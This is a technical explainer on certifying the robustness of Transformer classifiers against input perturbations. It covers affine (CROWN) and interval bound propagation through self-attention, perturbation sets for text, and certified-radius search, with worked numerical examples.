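# Certifying the robustness of Transformer networks: how self-attention is bounded

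## What a robustness certificate proves, and how it is computed for a feedforward network

A neural network classifier computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. Small changes to the input, often too small for a person to notice or care about, can flip that prediction. Such changes are called adversarial perturbations, and they may be faint noise spread over an image's pixels or a synonym substituted for a word in a text. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) describes synonym substitution as an effective attack on language models built as Transformers, which are networks organised around an operation called self-attention.

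A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a network's prediction stays the same for every input in a stated set around a given input. An attack can prove that the network is fragile at that input by finding a nearby input that changes the prediction, but a failed attack proves very little, because the search may have missed such an input.

### The property, and what counts as a proof of it

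Anyone who wants a certificate must first specify the perturbation set, the set of inputs that the certificate covers. The usual choice is a ball containing all inputs x with ‖x − x₀‖_p ≤ ε, where x₀ is the original input, ε is the maximum size of the perturbation, and p determines how to measure it. With p = ∞, no coordinate may change by more than ε. With p = 2, ε limits the Euclidean distance from x₀, and with p = 1, it limits the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates. For text, *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the first verification algorithm for Transformers, represents a sentence as a sequence of embeddings (vectors of numbers that stand for the words). It lets the embedding at each chosen position vary within its own ball and keeps the other embeddings fixed.

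The other ingredient is the margin: the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class. The prediction holds while the margin is positive. So the whole property comes down to one number,

δ = min { margin(x) : x in the perturbation set },

and the prediction is safe from that rival exactly when δ > 0. With more than two classes there is one such minimum for each rival, and all of them have to be positive.

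To certify robustness, it is enough to prove a positive lower bound on δ, since δ must then be positive too. The margin at any one input in the set is an upper bound on δ, so an attacker searches for an input where the margin is negative. A verifier (a program that attempts to prove robustness) instead computes a lower bound on δ and tries to raise it above zero.

A failed proof is therefore not a counterexample. Suppose the lower bound is −0.3. The true minimum could also be −0.3, in which case some input in the set changes the prediction, or it could be +2, in which case the bound is loose and no input does. The bound alone cannot distinguish these cases. Liu and colleagues call it a false alarm when the computed bounds violate the property but the network does not.

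A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false statement. It is complete if, given enough time, it determines whether each statement is true or false. A method that only computes lower bounds can be sound without being complete, and most work on Transformers has gone into such methods.

The annual competition for these programs scores them on the same distinctions. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a genuine counterexample, earned nothing for an "unknown" or a timeout, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. For most instances, nobody knows the right answer in advance, so when tools disagreed, the organisers required the tool that reported a violation to produce the offending input. Anyone can check that input by running the network on it,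 but there is no such quick check for a claim that the property holds for every input.

### Why not compute the minimum exactly

Computing δ exactly is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time on every instance unless P = NP. This holds even for networks whose only nonlinearity is the ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, gave the original argument. They start from 3-SAT, the logic problem of finding true-or-false values for some variables so that every clause, a group of three variables or negated variables, has at least one true member. Each variable becomes a network input that has to sit near 0 or 1. Each clause becomes a small piece of network that computes

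1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which equals 1 if at least one of the three members q is 1, and 0 if all of them are 0. A last neuron adds up the clauses. Its value reaches the number of clauses exactly when the logic problem has a solution, so a fast exact verifier would also be a fast solver for 3-SAT.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in this proof. They also showed that the problem remains hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) shows that even for ReLU networks only four neurons wide, with a single input between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard to tell whether the minimum output is zero or well above zero. Approximating δ with a guarantee is therefore no easier, in the worst case, than computing it exactly.

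*Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) shows fairly clearly why certification is difficult. If an input in an ℓ₁ or ℓ∞ ball violates the property, we can record whether each ReLU receives a positive or a negative number at that input. With those signs fixed, the network is a linear function, and finding a violating input is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. Every violation therefore has a short proof. But n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ sign patterns, and proving that no violation exists requires ruling out all of them. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) lists the problem of deciding whether the property holds for every allowed input as co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. The problem is in P for networks without ReLUs.

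The same picture explains how a sound and complete verifier can exist. Katz and colleagues prove completeness by showing that, given enough time, the verifier can split on every ReLU, with one branch for each sign, until each remaining piece is a linear problem.

Transformers add a further difficulty. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) proves that for some classes of Transformer encoders, no algorithm can decide whether any input produces a given output. The problem becomes decidable with fixed-width arithmetic, which real computers use, but deciding it may take a great deal of computation. Neither result rules out a proof about one sentence and a small ball around it, but they help explain why the field has mostly settled for good lower bounds.

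### One encoder layer, written out

These methods certify encoders, the part of the Transformer architecture that classifiers such as BERT use. The input is a matrix X with n rows, one for each position in the sequence, and m columns, one for each embedding coordinate. A layer with a single attention head computes the following.

| Step | Formula | Shape |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Queries, keys, values | Q = XW_Q, K = XW_K, V = XW_V | n × d each |
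| Attention scores | S = QKᵀ/√d | n × n |
| Softmax, row by row | P_ij = exp(S_ij) / Σ_k exp(S_ik) | n × n |
| Weighted sum | A = PV | n × d |
| Residual connection, layer normalisation | Y = norm(X + AW_O) | n × m |
| Feedforward part | F = ReLU(YW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂ | n × m |
| Residual connection, layer normalisation | norm(Y + F) | n × m |

The matrices W and the vectors b hold trained constants. The score S_ij is the scaled dot product of the query at position i with the key at position j. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive numbers that sum to 1, and row i of A is the average of the value vectors at all positions, weighted by the numbers in row i. The residual connection adds a step's input back to its output. Layer normalisation subtracts each row's mean from the row, divides by the row's standard deviation and rescales the result with trained constants.

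A layer with several heads runs the first four steps in parallel, each head with its own matrices, and concatenates the results before applying W_O. The model stacks several of these layers, and a final pooling step turns the last layer's output into one score for each class.

The main models that Shi and colleagues verified were small, with at most three layers, four heads, and hidden sizes of 256 for attention and 512 for the feedforward part. Six years later, Liu and colleagues include TinyBERT, a compressed relative of BERT, among their models, but still describe the verification of Transformers as at "a very early stage".

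### Affine bounds

Only part of this layer is new to verification. The feedforward part consists of affine maps and ReLUs, and good methods for bounding those existed before anyone tried them on Transformers. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced the main one, CROWN. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, uses the same kind of bound and adds a search. The method also appears under the name DeepPoly, which *STR-Cert* (Shao, Fesser and Kwiatkowska, 2024) describes as algorithmically equivalent to CROWN.

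CROWN bounds each neuron above and below by affine functions, which are weighted sums of earlier quantities plus a constant. These are convenient because composing two affine functions gives another affine function. The ReLU is the only step that is not affine, so CROWN replaces it with two straight lines, one above it and one below. Replacing a nonlinear function with simpler upper and lower bounds is called a relaxation.

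Let z be the number that goes into a ReLU, and suppose that z stays within [l, u] for every input in the perturbation set. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU passes z through unchanged. If u ≤ 0, it returns zero. Either way a single line describes it exactly and the bound loses nothing. The remaining case is a range that straddles zero, l < 0 < u, and there

a·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ (u/(u − l))·(z − l), for any slope a between 0 and 1.

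The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope a can be chosen freely. Zhang and colleagues take a = 1 when u ≥ |l| and a = 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the lower line and the ReLU.

The slope of the lower line noticeably affects how large a perturbation can be certified. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one. On an image classifier with seven layers of 1,024 neurons, choosing the slope adaptively raised the average ℓ∞ perturbation that Zhang and colleagues could certify by 26%, from 0.00134 to 0.00169, and took a little under twice the computing time.

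Next comes the substitution rule. The margin is an affine function of the last hidden layer's outputs hᵢ, say Σ wᵢhᵢ + b. (It pays to subtract the rival's output weights from the correct class's weights before doing anything else. Bounding the two scores separately and subtracting afterwards throws away whatever they have in common.) To get a lower bound, go through the weights one at a time:

- where wᵢ is positive, a smaller hᵢ gives a smaller margin, so put the lower line in place of hᵢ;
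- where wᵢ is negative, a larger hᵢ gives a smaller margin, so put in the upper line.

The bound is now an affine function of the ReLU inputs zᵢ. Each zᵢ is an affine function of the previous layer's outputs, so the bound can be moved back a layer. Repeating this until only the network's input is left is called backward propagation of bounds. No replacement raises the right-hand side, so the final expression is a sound lower bound. For an upper bound on a neuron, the two lines swap roles.

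Most of the work is in computing the ranges [l, u] assumed for z, which must also be sound and must be known before anyone can draw the lines. CROWN computes them by running the whole backward procedure once for every layer, starting with the first, and treating that layer's neurons as the output. For L layers of r neurons, the amount of computation grows as L²r³, which is polynomial, whereas an exact solver may have to check up to 2ⁿ sign patterns. In 2018 Zhang and colleagues bounded a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. They reported that the exact solver Reluplex could take several hours on 300 neurons.

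The last step turns an affine bound into a number. The substitutions have produced a vector w and a constant c with margin(x) ≥ w·x + c on the whole perturbation set. Over the ball of radius ε around x₀, the smallest value of the right-hand side is

w·x₀ + c − ε‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The norm with index q is the dual of the norm with index p, and it measures the most that a perturbation of size 1 can change a weighted sum. If p = ∞, then q = 1, and in the worst case every coordinate moves by ε against the sign of its weight, so the decreases add up. If p = 2, then q = 2, and the worst perturbation points opposite to w. If p = 1, then q = ∞, and the worst perturbation moves only the coordinate whose weight is largest in absolute value, by the full ε. An upper bound has the same form with a plus sign. When several words are perturbed, each within its own ball, Shi and colleagues subtract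 one such term for each perturbed position. This step gives the exact minimum of the affine function, so all the looseness comes from the lines that bound the ReLUs.

### A case with two neurons

Take a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

z₁ = 2x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ + x₂, margin = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) + 2.

The original input x₀ = (1, 0) gives z₁ = 2, z₂ = 1 and a margin of 3. Each coordinate can move by up to ε = 1, so the allowed inputs form the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 around x₀.

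The ranges come first. z₁ can move by 2 + 1 = 3 in either direction, so it lies in [−1, 5]. z₂ can move by 2 and lies in [−1, 3]. Both straddle zero. ReLU(z₁) enters the margin with weight +1 and needs its lower line, and since 5 ≥ 1 the slope is 1: ReLU(z₁) ≥ z₁. ReLU(z₂) enters with weight −1 and needs its upper line, which has slope 3/(3 + 1): ReLU(z₂) ≤ 0.75(z₂ + 1). Putting both in gives

margin ≥ z₁ − 0.75(z₂ + 1) + 2 = 1.25x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 1.25.

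At x₀ the right-hand side equals 2.5. The weights have ℓ₁ norm 1.25 + 0.25 = 1.5, so the margin is at least 2.5 − 1.5 = 1, which certifies the prediction. The lines remain valid for an ℓ₂ ball of the same radius, because that ball lies inside the ℓ∞ ball. The ℓ₂ norm of the weights then replaces the ℓ₁ norm, and the bound rises to about 1.23.

Interval propagation, which tracks only a lowest and a highest value for each neuron, fails to certify the ℓ∞ ball. From ReLU(z₁) ≥ 0 and ReLU(z₂) ≤ 3, it gets a lower bound of 0 − 3 + 2 = −1. These two extremes can't occur together, because ReLU(z₂) reaches 3 only at x = (2, 1), where ReLU(z₁) is 5. The affine bound keeps x₁ and x₂ in the formula, so most of the variation the two neurons share cancels.

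| ε | True minimum of the margin | Affine lower bound | Interval lower bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | −2 | −3 |

At ε = 2 the affine bound also fails. The ranges grow to [−4, 8] and [−3, 5], the bound becomes 1.375x₁ + 0.375x₂ + 0.125, and its minimum over the ball is 1.5 − 2 × 1.75 = −2. The true minimum is 1, at x = (−1, 2), so no input in the set changes the prediction, even though the bound cannot certify this. A slope of ½ for the lower line would raise the bound to −0.5, because the slope that leaves the least area around one ReLU need not be the best slope for the margin. No slope between 0 and 1 does better here, so certifying this set requires a different method.

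### Two assumptions that attention breaks

The method so far relies on every nonlinearity having a single input. A ReLU takes one number, so one range and two lines are enough to enclose it. The same is true of tanh and the sigmoid, which Zhang and colleagues also cover. Attention, however, multiplies and divides quantities that all vary with the perturbation, which Shi and colleagues call cross-nonlinearity. Each score S_ij is a sum of d products of a query coordinate and a key coordinate, softmax divides one varying quantity by another, and the weighted sum PV multiplies varying quantities again. The graph of a product over a rectangle is a saddle-shaped surface, which two lines cannot enclose. The substitution rule is also hard to apply, because it picks a line by the sign of a fixed weight. In the product of a query and a key, the "weight" on the key is the query, whose sign may change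 within the perturbation set.

The method also benefits when positions do not mix. The feedforward part of an encoder layer applies the same function to each row of Y separately, so the bounds for one word's row never involve another word's row. In an attention layer, however, row i of A depends on every row of X, which is called cross-position dependency. A backward pass through an attention layer therefore has to carry coefficients for every pair of positions, even if the perturbation changes only one word.

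## Choosing which input changes to cover and finding the largest safe radius

A verifier proves robustness only for the perturbation set it is given, so a sound proof can still be useless if the set leaves out the changes that matter. The table lists the four main options for this set, where eᵢ is the original embedding at position i.

| Perturbation set | What it contains | What a certificate guarantees |
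| --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding ball at t positions | All inputs with ‖xᵢ − eᵢ‖_p ≤ ε at t chosen positions and xᵢ = eᵢ elsewhere | No small shift of those t vectors changes the prediction, whether or not the shifted vectors match words |
| Pixel box | All images whose pixel values each lie within ε of the original and between 0 and 1 | No image that close changes the prediction |
| Synonym sets | All texts whose word at each position i comes from a list S(x, i) | No combination of listed synonyms changes the prediction |
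| Text edits | All texts within a budget of insertions, deletions, substitutions or other edits | No edited text within the budget changes the prediction, even if its length differs |

Shi and colleagues use the embedding ball. Each proof covers one choice of t perturbed positions, and a text with n positions has C(n, t) such choices. A 30-word sentence has 30 single positions, 435 pairs and 4,060 triples. One proof with all 30 vectors free to move would cover every choice, but only for a smaller ε. In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran their main tests with one perturbed position. They left out experiments with more than three because the radius becomes so small that methods are hard to compare.

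The pixel box is the easiest of the four to interpret because, as Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) note in *NLP Verification*, every point in it is an image. An image Transformer cuts the picture into patches and turns each patch into an embedding, so a pixel box perturbs every position at once.

### What an embedding ball covers

Sentences are discrete, and most points in an embedding ball match no text. Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch the embedding gap. They study classifiers that receive a single vector for the whole sentence and find that smaller balls are easier to verify but capture fewer real paraphrases. Regions built around the embeddings of actual paraphrases were easier to verify than the balls and captured more paraphrases.

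A ball can also contain text that deserves a different label. In one of their examples, a user asks whether a chatbot is human, and a language model rephrases this as a different question, whether someone enjoys conversation. If both sentences fall inside a certified region, the proof guarantees that the classifier gets the second one wrong.

You can check whether a list of synonyms lies inside a certified ball by computing each synonym's distance from the original word in embedding space. Suppose embeddings have two coordinates and "good" sits at (0.2, 0.5). A verifier has certified this one word position three times, with radius 0.55 for p = 1, 0.45 for p = 2 and 0.35 for p = ∞.

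| Word | Shift from "good" | ℓ₁ distance | ℓ₂ distance | ℓ∞ distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| decent | (−0.1, −0.2) | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| fine | (0.3, −0.3) | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| great | (0.5, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| superb | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| *Certified radius* | | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

"Decent" lies inside all three balls. "Fine" lies outside only the ℓ₁ ball and "great" lies inside only that ball, but each word needs just one certificate, so both pass. "Superb" lies outside all three, so the certificates don't show whether it would change the label, but running the network once with "superb" in place would. If "bad" were at (0.3, 0.6), all three balls would contain it, and the certificates would prove that the network gives "bad" the same label as "good".

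Switching between norms like this works only when a single word changes. If two words change together, both distances must be within the certified radius for the same norm. That radius must be computed with both positions perturbed, because separate one-word certificates don't cover simultaneous changes.

A more direct approach starts from the list itself. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) encloses the vectors of all allowed words at a position in the smallest box that holds them. For the five words above, this box is [0.1, 0.7] × [0.2, 0.8], with an area of 0.36. An ℓ₂ ball around "good" needs a radius of 0.5 to reach all five and has an area of about 0.79. The box still contains points that match no word, but it always includes every listed synonym.

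The value of the guarantee then depends on which substitutions are on the list. Jia and colleagues take up to eight nearest neighbours of each word in a vector space designed to keep antonyms apart, and use a language model to screen out substitutions that make the text implausible. They applied the method to small recurrent, convolutional and attention models. *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (2021) later certified Transformers against synonym substitutions at every position.

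### When it is enough to try everything

If each of n words has k alternatives, there are C(n, t)·kᵗ texts with exactly t changed words, and (k + 1)ⁿ texts in all. For n = 30 and k = 8:

| Words changed | Texts to check | Time at 1,000 texts per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 240 | 0.24 seconds |
| 2 | 27,840 | 28 seconds |
| 3 | about 2.1 million | 35 minutes |
| any number | about 4 × 10²⁸ | about 10¹⁸ years |

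Enumeration gives an exact answer, so there is little reason to compute a bound for one or two substitutions from short lists. Bounds become necessary when many words can change at once. The median film review used by Jia and colleagues has 10³¹ possible variants, too many to enumerate.

Boxes cannot express a limit such as "at most two changes anywhere in the text", because each position's box must allow for a change at that position, so all the positions can change at once. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) show in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* that in the extreme case, where any character may replace any other, even a limit of one replacement produces a set of boxes that contains every text of the same length. No useful classifier gives all of those texts the same label.

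### Edits that change the length

Insertions and deletions cause a more basic problem because all the methods so far assume a fixed number of positions, and deleting one word shifts every later word by one place. The usual measure for such changes is the Levenshtein distance, the minimum number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other.

Trying every possible edit is slow even at distance 1. Abad Rocamora and colleagues count up to 33,742 neighbours for one text in a film-review dataset and up to 85,686 in AG-News, a news dataset. Their method, LipsLev, bounds how much one edit can change the margin and divides the margin by that bound. On AG-News, it proved 38.8% of predictions correct and robust to one edit, taking about 0.01 seconds per text. Trying every edit took 29 seconds per text and showed that the true figure was 62.07%. But LipsLev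 covers only convolutional networks. Extending it to Transformers is hard, partly because standard self-attention has no finite bound of this kind, and partly because a Transformer's tokenizer merges characters into larger units before the network receives them.

*CERT-ED* (2024) and *AdaptDel* (2025) randomly delete parts of the text and certify the majority vote over many shortened copies, so their certificates hold only with high probability. Their perturbation sets, defined by edit distance, also come no closer to capturing meaning. *AdaptDel* describes edit distance as a syntactic stand-in for attacks that preserve meaning.

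### ARC-Tran: a Transformer layer as a recurrent network

*A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2024) introduces ARC-Tran, a deterministic method that handles edits of this sort. It applies to Transformers with a single decoder layer, in which each position attends only to itself and to earlier positions.

The user specifies the edits as a small program. Each edit has a rule for which words it matches, a rule for what replaces them, and a maximum number of uses. Suppose the program may delete "to" or "the" once and may change "movie" to "film" or "movies" once. It can then produce nine texts from "to the movie", including the original.

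ARC-Tran extends ARC, a method for LSTMs (a type of recurrent network) introduced in *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (2021). A recurrent network reads a text from left to right and carries a hidden state, a summary of what it has read so far. ARC keeps a table with an entry for each combination of original words consumed, words in the edited text so far, and edits used. It uses earlier entries to compute each new one, which is a single box containing all the hidden states the network could have at that point. The table stays small even when the number of edited texts is huge.

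Attention doesn't fit this scheme directly, because the last position uses the keys and values of all earlier positions. ARC could store those as one long list, but the boxes would then include lists from texts that exceed the edit budget. For example, suppose the text is "A B" and one substitution may turn A into a or B into b. The permitted results are "a B" and "A b", but the smallest box containing both of their lists also contains the list for "a b", which takes two substitutions.

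The solution is to compute attention one position at a time. Let sᵢ be the score of the last position's query with key i, let vᵢ be the value at position i, and let σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), the sigmoid. ARC-Tran starts from g₁ = s₁ and f₁ = v₁ and updates two running quantities:

gᵢ = log(exp(gᵢ₋₁) + exp(sᵢ))

fᵢ = vᵢ·σ(sᵢ − gᵢ₋₁) + fᵢ₋₁·σ(gᵢ₋₁ − sᵢ)

Here g is the logarithm of the total unnormalised softmax weight so far, and f is the weighted average of the values so far. After the last position, f equals the attention output exactly. With scores 0, log 3 and log 4 and values 1, 5 and 0, the second step gives f₂ = 5 × ¾ + 1 × ¼ = 4 and g₂ = log 4. The third step gives f₃ = 0 × ½ + 4 × ½ = 2. The ordinary softmax formula gives the same result, (1 × 1 + 3 × 5 + 4 × 0)/8 = 2. The two updates are the two recurrent layers in the title, and each step depends only on the one before it, as ARC requires.

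Transformers add a position vector to each word's embedding, so a word that moves from position j to position i needs the position vector for i instead of the one for j. ARC-Tran therefore keeps the two parts separate until the word's final position is determined. It also tightens the intervals by writing the update for f in two equivalent forms, bounding both, and keeping the overlap of the two intervals.

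The evaluation uses a one-layer network with two attention heads on SST2, a dataset of short film-review excerpts. The allowed changes are repeating up to two words immediately after themselves and replacing up to two words with synonyms. The sets of changed inputs are small enough to enumerate, so the last column gives the true worst-case accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy on original texts | Certified by ARC-Tran | Correct on every edited text |
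| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 79.90% | 9.06% | 63.32% |
| Random edited texts added | 80.51% | 8.95% | 67.33% |
| Adversarial texts added (HotFlip) | 79.79% | 14.22% | 71.22% |
| Training on ARC-Tran's bounds | 79.19% | 64.80% | 72.71% |

The method is very loose on the normally trained network, certifying 9% of texts when the network is robust on 63%. Training on the bounds closes most of that gap. Compared with HotFlip, it raises true robustness by only 1.5 percentage points but certified accuracy by about 50, so most of the gain in certified accuracy comes from the network being easier to bound.

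ARC-Tran is still a prototype. The test network has no layer normalisation, and the step-by-step computation is slower on a GPU than ordinary attention. A second layer would also be an obstacle, because its keys and values are attention outputs, each computed with a different query.

No direct successor for deeper Transformers seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work, *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), covers other architectures. It certifies state-space models such as Mamba, and some recurrent networks, when any number of copies of a perturbed passage precedes the text. Xie and Alanwar say that existing verifiers for sequence models are limited to inputs of a given length.

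### Finding the largest radius

For a ball or a pixel box, ε is still open. The certified radius is the largest ε at which a given method proves the prediction unchanged, and both Shi and colleagues and Huang and colleagues find it by binary search:

1. Confirm that the margin is positive at the original input, and set low = 0.
2. Double a trial value of ε until the verifier fails, and call that value high.
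3. Run the verifier halfway between low and high. If it succeeds, the midpoint becomes the new low; if it fails or runs out of time, the midpoint becomes the new high.
4. Repeat step 3 until high − low is below a chosen tolerance, then report low.

The two-neuron network from the previous section shows how this goes. Its affine lower bound on the margin is 4 − 3ε for any ε of at least ½, so the verifier succeeds at ε = 1 and fails at ε = 2. With a tolerance of 0.1, the search takes four more queries:

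| ε | Affine lower bound | New low and high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 and 1.5 |
| 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 and 1.5 |
| 1.375 | −0.125 | 1.25 and 1.375 |
| 1.3125 | 0.0625 | 1.3125 and 1.375 |

The search returns 1.3125, and a smaller tolerance would bring the result closer to 4/3. With interval propagation, the same search approaches 0.6. The margin's true minimum stays positive until ε = 4. A certified radius therefore depends on the bounding method as well as the network.

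Each query halves the gap between low and high, so a starting gap of 1 and a tolerance of 0.0001 require 14 queries. Huang and colleagues report about 15 queries per instance (one sentence with one perturbed position). On three-layer networks, their method takes up to 100 seconds per query, or about 25 minutes per instance. The baseline, which uses the bounds of Shi and colleagues, takes up to 21 seconds per query, or about five minutes per instance.

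The reported radius is safe even if the verifier sometimes misses a proof. Smaller balls lie inside larger ones, so a proof at one radius covers every smaller radius. Huang and colleagues adjust their bounds by gradient descent, which sometimes misses a better solution, and a failure at one midpoint can stop the search too early. The reported radius is then smaller than necessary. Any input known to change the prediction sets an upper limit on the radius, since no sound verifier can succeed on a ball that contains it. Shi and colleagues get such a limit by finding the nearest word that flips the label.

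There is less to search for with synonym sets and edits. Xie and Alanwar scale their synonym boxes by a factor between 0 and 1, but only a proof at factor 1 is sure to cover every listed word, because a box scaled by 0.9 may contain none of the synonyms. An edit budget is a whole number, so the search can try one edit, then two, and stop at the first failure.

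## Interval propagation through an attention layer

Interval propagation, also called interval bound propagation (IBP), is the least computationally demanding way to bound a network over a perturbation set. It carries only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron from layer to layer. On the two-neuron network above, its bounds were looser than affine bounds but still usable. Attention makes them far looser, and working through a single attention head by hand shows why.

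### The rules of interval arithmetic

Suppose u lies in [a, b] and v lies in [c, d].

| Operation | Interval for the result |
| --- | --- |
| u + v | [a + c, b + d] |
| u − v | [a − d, b − c] |
| u·v | From the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd |
| exp(u) | [exp(a), exp(b)] |
| u/v, if c > 0 | The product rule applied to [a, b] and [1/d, 1/c] |

The product u·v is linear in each variable when the other is fixed, so its minimum and maximum over the rectangle occur at corners, and four products are enough to find them.

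Affine layers have a faster rule, which Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) write in terms of centres and radii in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. If the inputs have centres μ and radii r, the outputs of Wx + b have centres Wμ + b and radii |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. Jia and colleagues added rules for the products and softmax in attention. They bound a dot product by bounding each of its terms and adding the results.

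Each rule gives the exact range of its result when u and v can vary independently. If they depend on each other, the method is still sound because the interval contains every possible value, but the interval may also contain impossible ones. For example, u − u is always zero, yet for u in [−1, 1] the subtraction rule gives [−2, 2]. Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024), in *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again*, add 1 + x + 2y to 1 − x − 2y + z, with all three variables in [−1, 1]. The sum, 2 + z, lies in [1, 3], but interval arithmetic gives [−5, 9]. Interval arithmetic gives the exact range of a formula built from these operations if each variable appears only once, but attention formulas use the same variables many times.

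### One head and two tokens

Take a sequence of two tokens with one-dimensional embeddings. The first is x, which can be anything in [−1, 1], and the second is the constant 1. All projections equal 1, so each token is its own query, key and value, and there is no scaling. We read the output at the first token, whose query is x. Its scores are

s₁ = x·x = x² and s₂ = x·1 = x,

its attention weights are

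p₁ = exp(s₁)/(exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)) and p₂ = exp(s₂)/(exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)),

and its output is p₁·x + p₂·1.

The weight p₁ depends only on the score difference s₁ − s₂ = x² − x, which has a minimum of −0.25 at x = ½ and a maximum of 2 at x = −1. The true range of p₁ is therefore from 1/(1 + exp(0.25)) = 0.438 to 1/(1 + exp(−2)) = 0.881. The output increases with x, so its true range is from −0.762 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 1.

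Naive interval propagation applies the rules of interval arithmetic one operation at a time. Both scores lie in [−1, 1], so both exponentials lie in [0.368, 2.718] and their sum lies in [0.736, 5.437]. Dividing each exponential's interval by the sum's interval gives [0.068, 3.69] for each weight.

| Quantity | True range | Naive intervals | Intervals with softmax rewritten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
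| s₁ = x·x | [0, 1] | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| s₂ = x | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| s₁ − s₂ | [−0.25, 2] | not computed | [−2, 2] |
| p₁ | [0.438, 0.881] | [0.068, 3.69] | [0.119, 0.881] |
| p₂ | [0.119, 0.562] | [0.068, 3.69] | [0.119, 0.881] |
| p₁·x | [−0.881, 0.5] | [−3.69, 3.69] | [−0.881, 0.881] |
| Output | [−0.762, 1] | [−3.63, 7.39] | [−0.762, 1.762] |

An attention weight cannot be 3.69, because the weights are positive and sum to 1. The division rule gets this value by dividing the largest numerator, 2.718, by the smallest denominator, 0.736. But exp(s₁) appears in both, so the calculation sets it to 2.718 in the numerator and 0.368 in the denominator at the same time.

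Dividing the top and bottom of softmax by exp(sᵢ) removes this conflict:

pᵢ = 1/Σⱼ exp(sⱼ − sᵢ).

The term with j = i is always exp(0) = 1. A program has to use the value 1 directly, because subtracting the interval for sᵢ from itself would bring the problem back. The denominator is therefore always above 1, so no weight can exceed 1. In the example, s₂ − s₁ lies in [−2, 2], so the computed interval is [0.119, 0.881] for p₁ and [−0.762, 1.762] for the output, as in the last column.

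The softmax rule of Jia and colleagues is equivalent. It gets the upper bound on an attention weight by setting that position's score to its highest value and all other scores to their lowest. If the scores can vary independently within their intervals, this bound is the exact maximum for that weight.

Suppose the final layer computes the margin as output + 1. Its true minimum is 0.238. Naive intervals give a lower bound of −2.63, which fails to certify the prediction, while the rewritten form gives 0.238, which certifies it. The rewritten form finds the exact minimum only because the worst case for every step happens to occur at the same input, x = −1. If the margin were 1.5 − output, its true minimum would be 0.5, but the rewritten form would give a lower bound of −0.262 and also fail to certify the prediction.

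### What the intervals leave out

Written out in full, the naive formula for the output contains x ten times. The interval [−3.63, 7.39] is the exact range of that formula when each of the ten copies can take its own value in [−1, 1]. Rewriting softmax removes some of the copies. The remaining error comes from four facts that the intervals don't record:

- x appears twice in x·x. The product rule allows one factor to be 1 and the other −1, so it gives [−1, 1]. A rule for squares would give [0, 1] and raise the lower bound on p₁ from 0.119 to 0.269.
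- The scores move together. The interval [−2, 2] for s₁ − s₂ includes −2, which would require s₁ = −1 and s₂ = 1. Writing the difference as (x − ½)² − ¼, where x appears once, gives the true range [−0.25, 2] and so the true range of p₁.
- The weights sum to one. The upper bound of 1.762 on the output sets both weights to 0.881. Replacing p₂ by 1 − p₁ turns the output into 1 − p₁·(1 − x), and the intervals [0.119, 0.881] for p₁ and [0, 2] for 1 − x then give the true output range, [−0.762, 1].
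- The weights and values are linked. p₁ reaches 0.881 only at x = −1, where the value it multiplies is −1. At x = 1 it is just 0.5. Interval propagation combines the weight 0.881 with the value 1, so its upper bound on p₁·x is 0.881 instead of 0.5.

In a real layer, each score is a sum of d products of different coordinates. There are too many to simplify by hand, so a verifier has to recover the dependencies between them automatically. For example, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) bounds the difference between two scores as a single quantity before applying softmax.

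In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) estimated two of these losses on tiny attention problems with a single row of scores. They solved the softmax step exactly, so it added no error. Treating the scores as independent lowered the final bound by 0.048 on average. Replacing the values by fixed lower bounds, which ignores their link to the scores, lowered it by another 0.157, about three times as much. Such small problems may not be representative of larger models.

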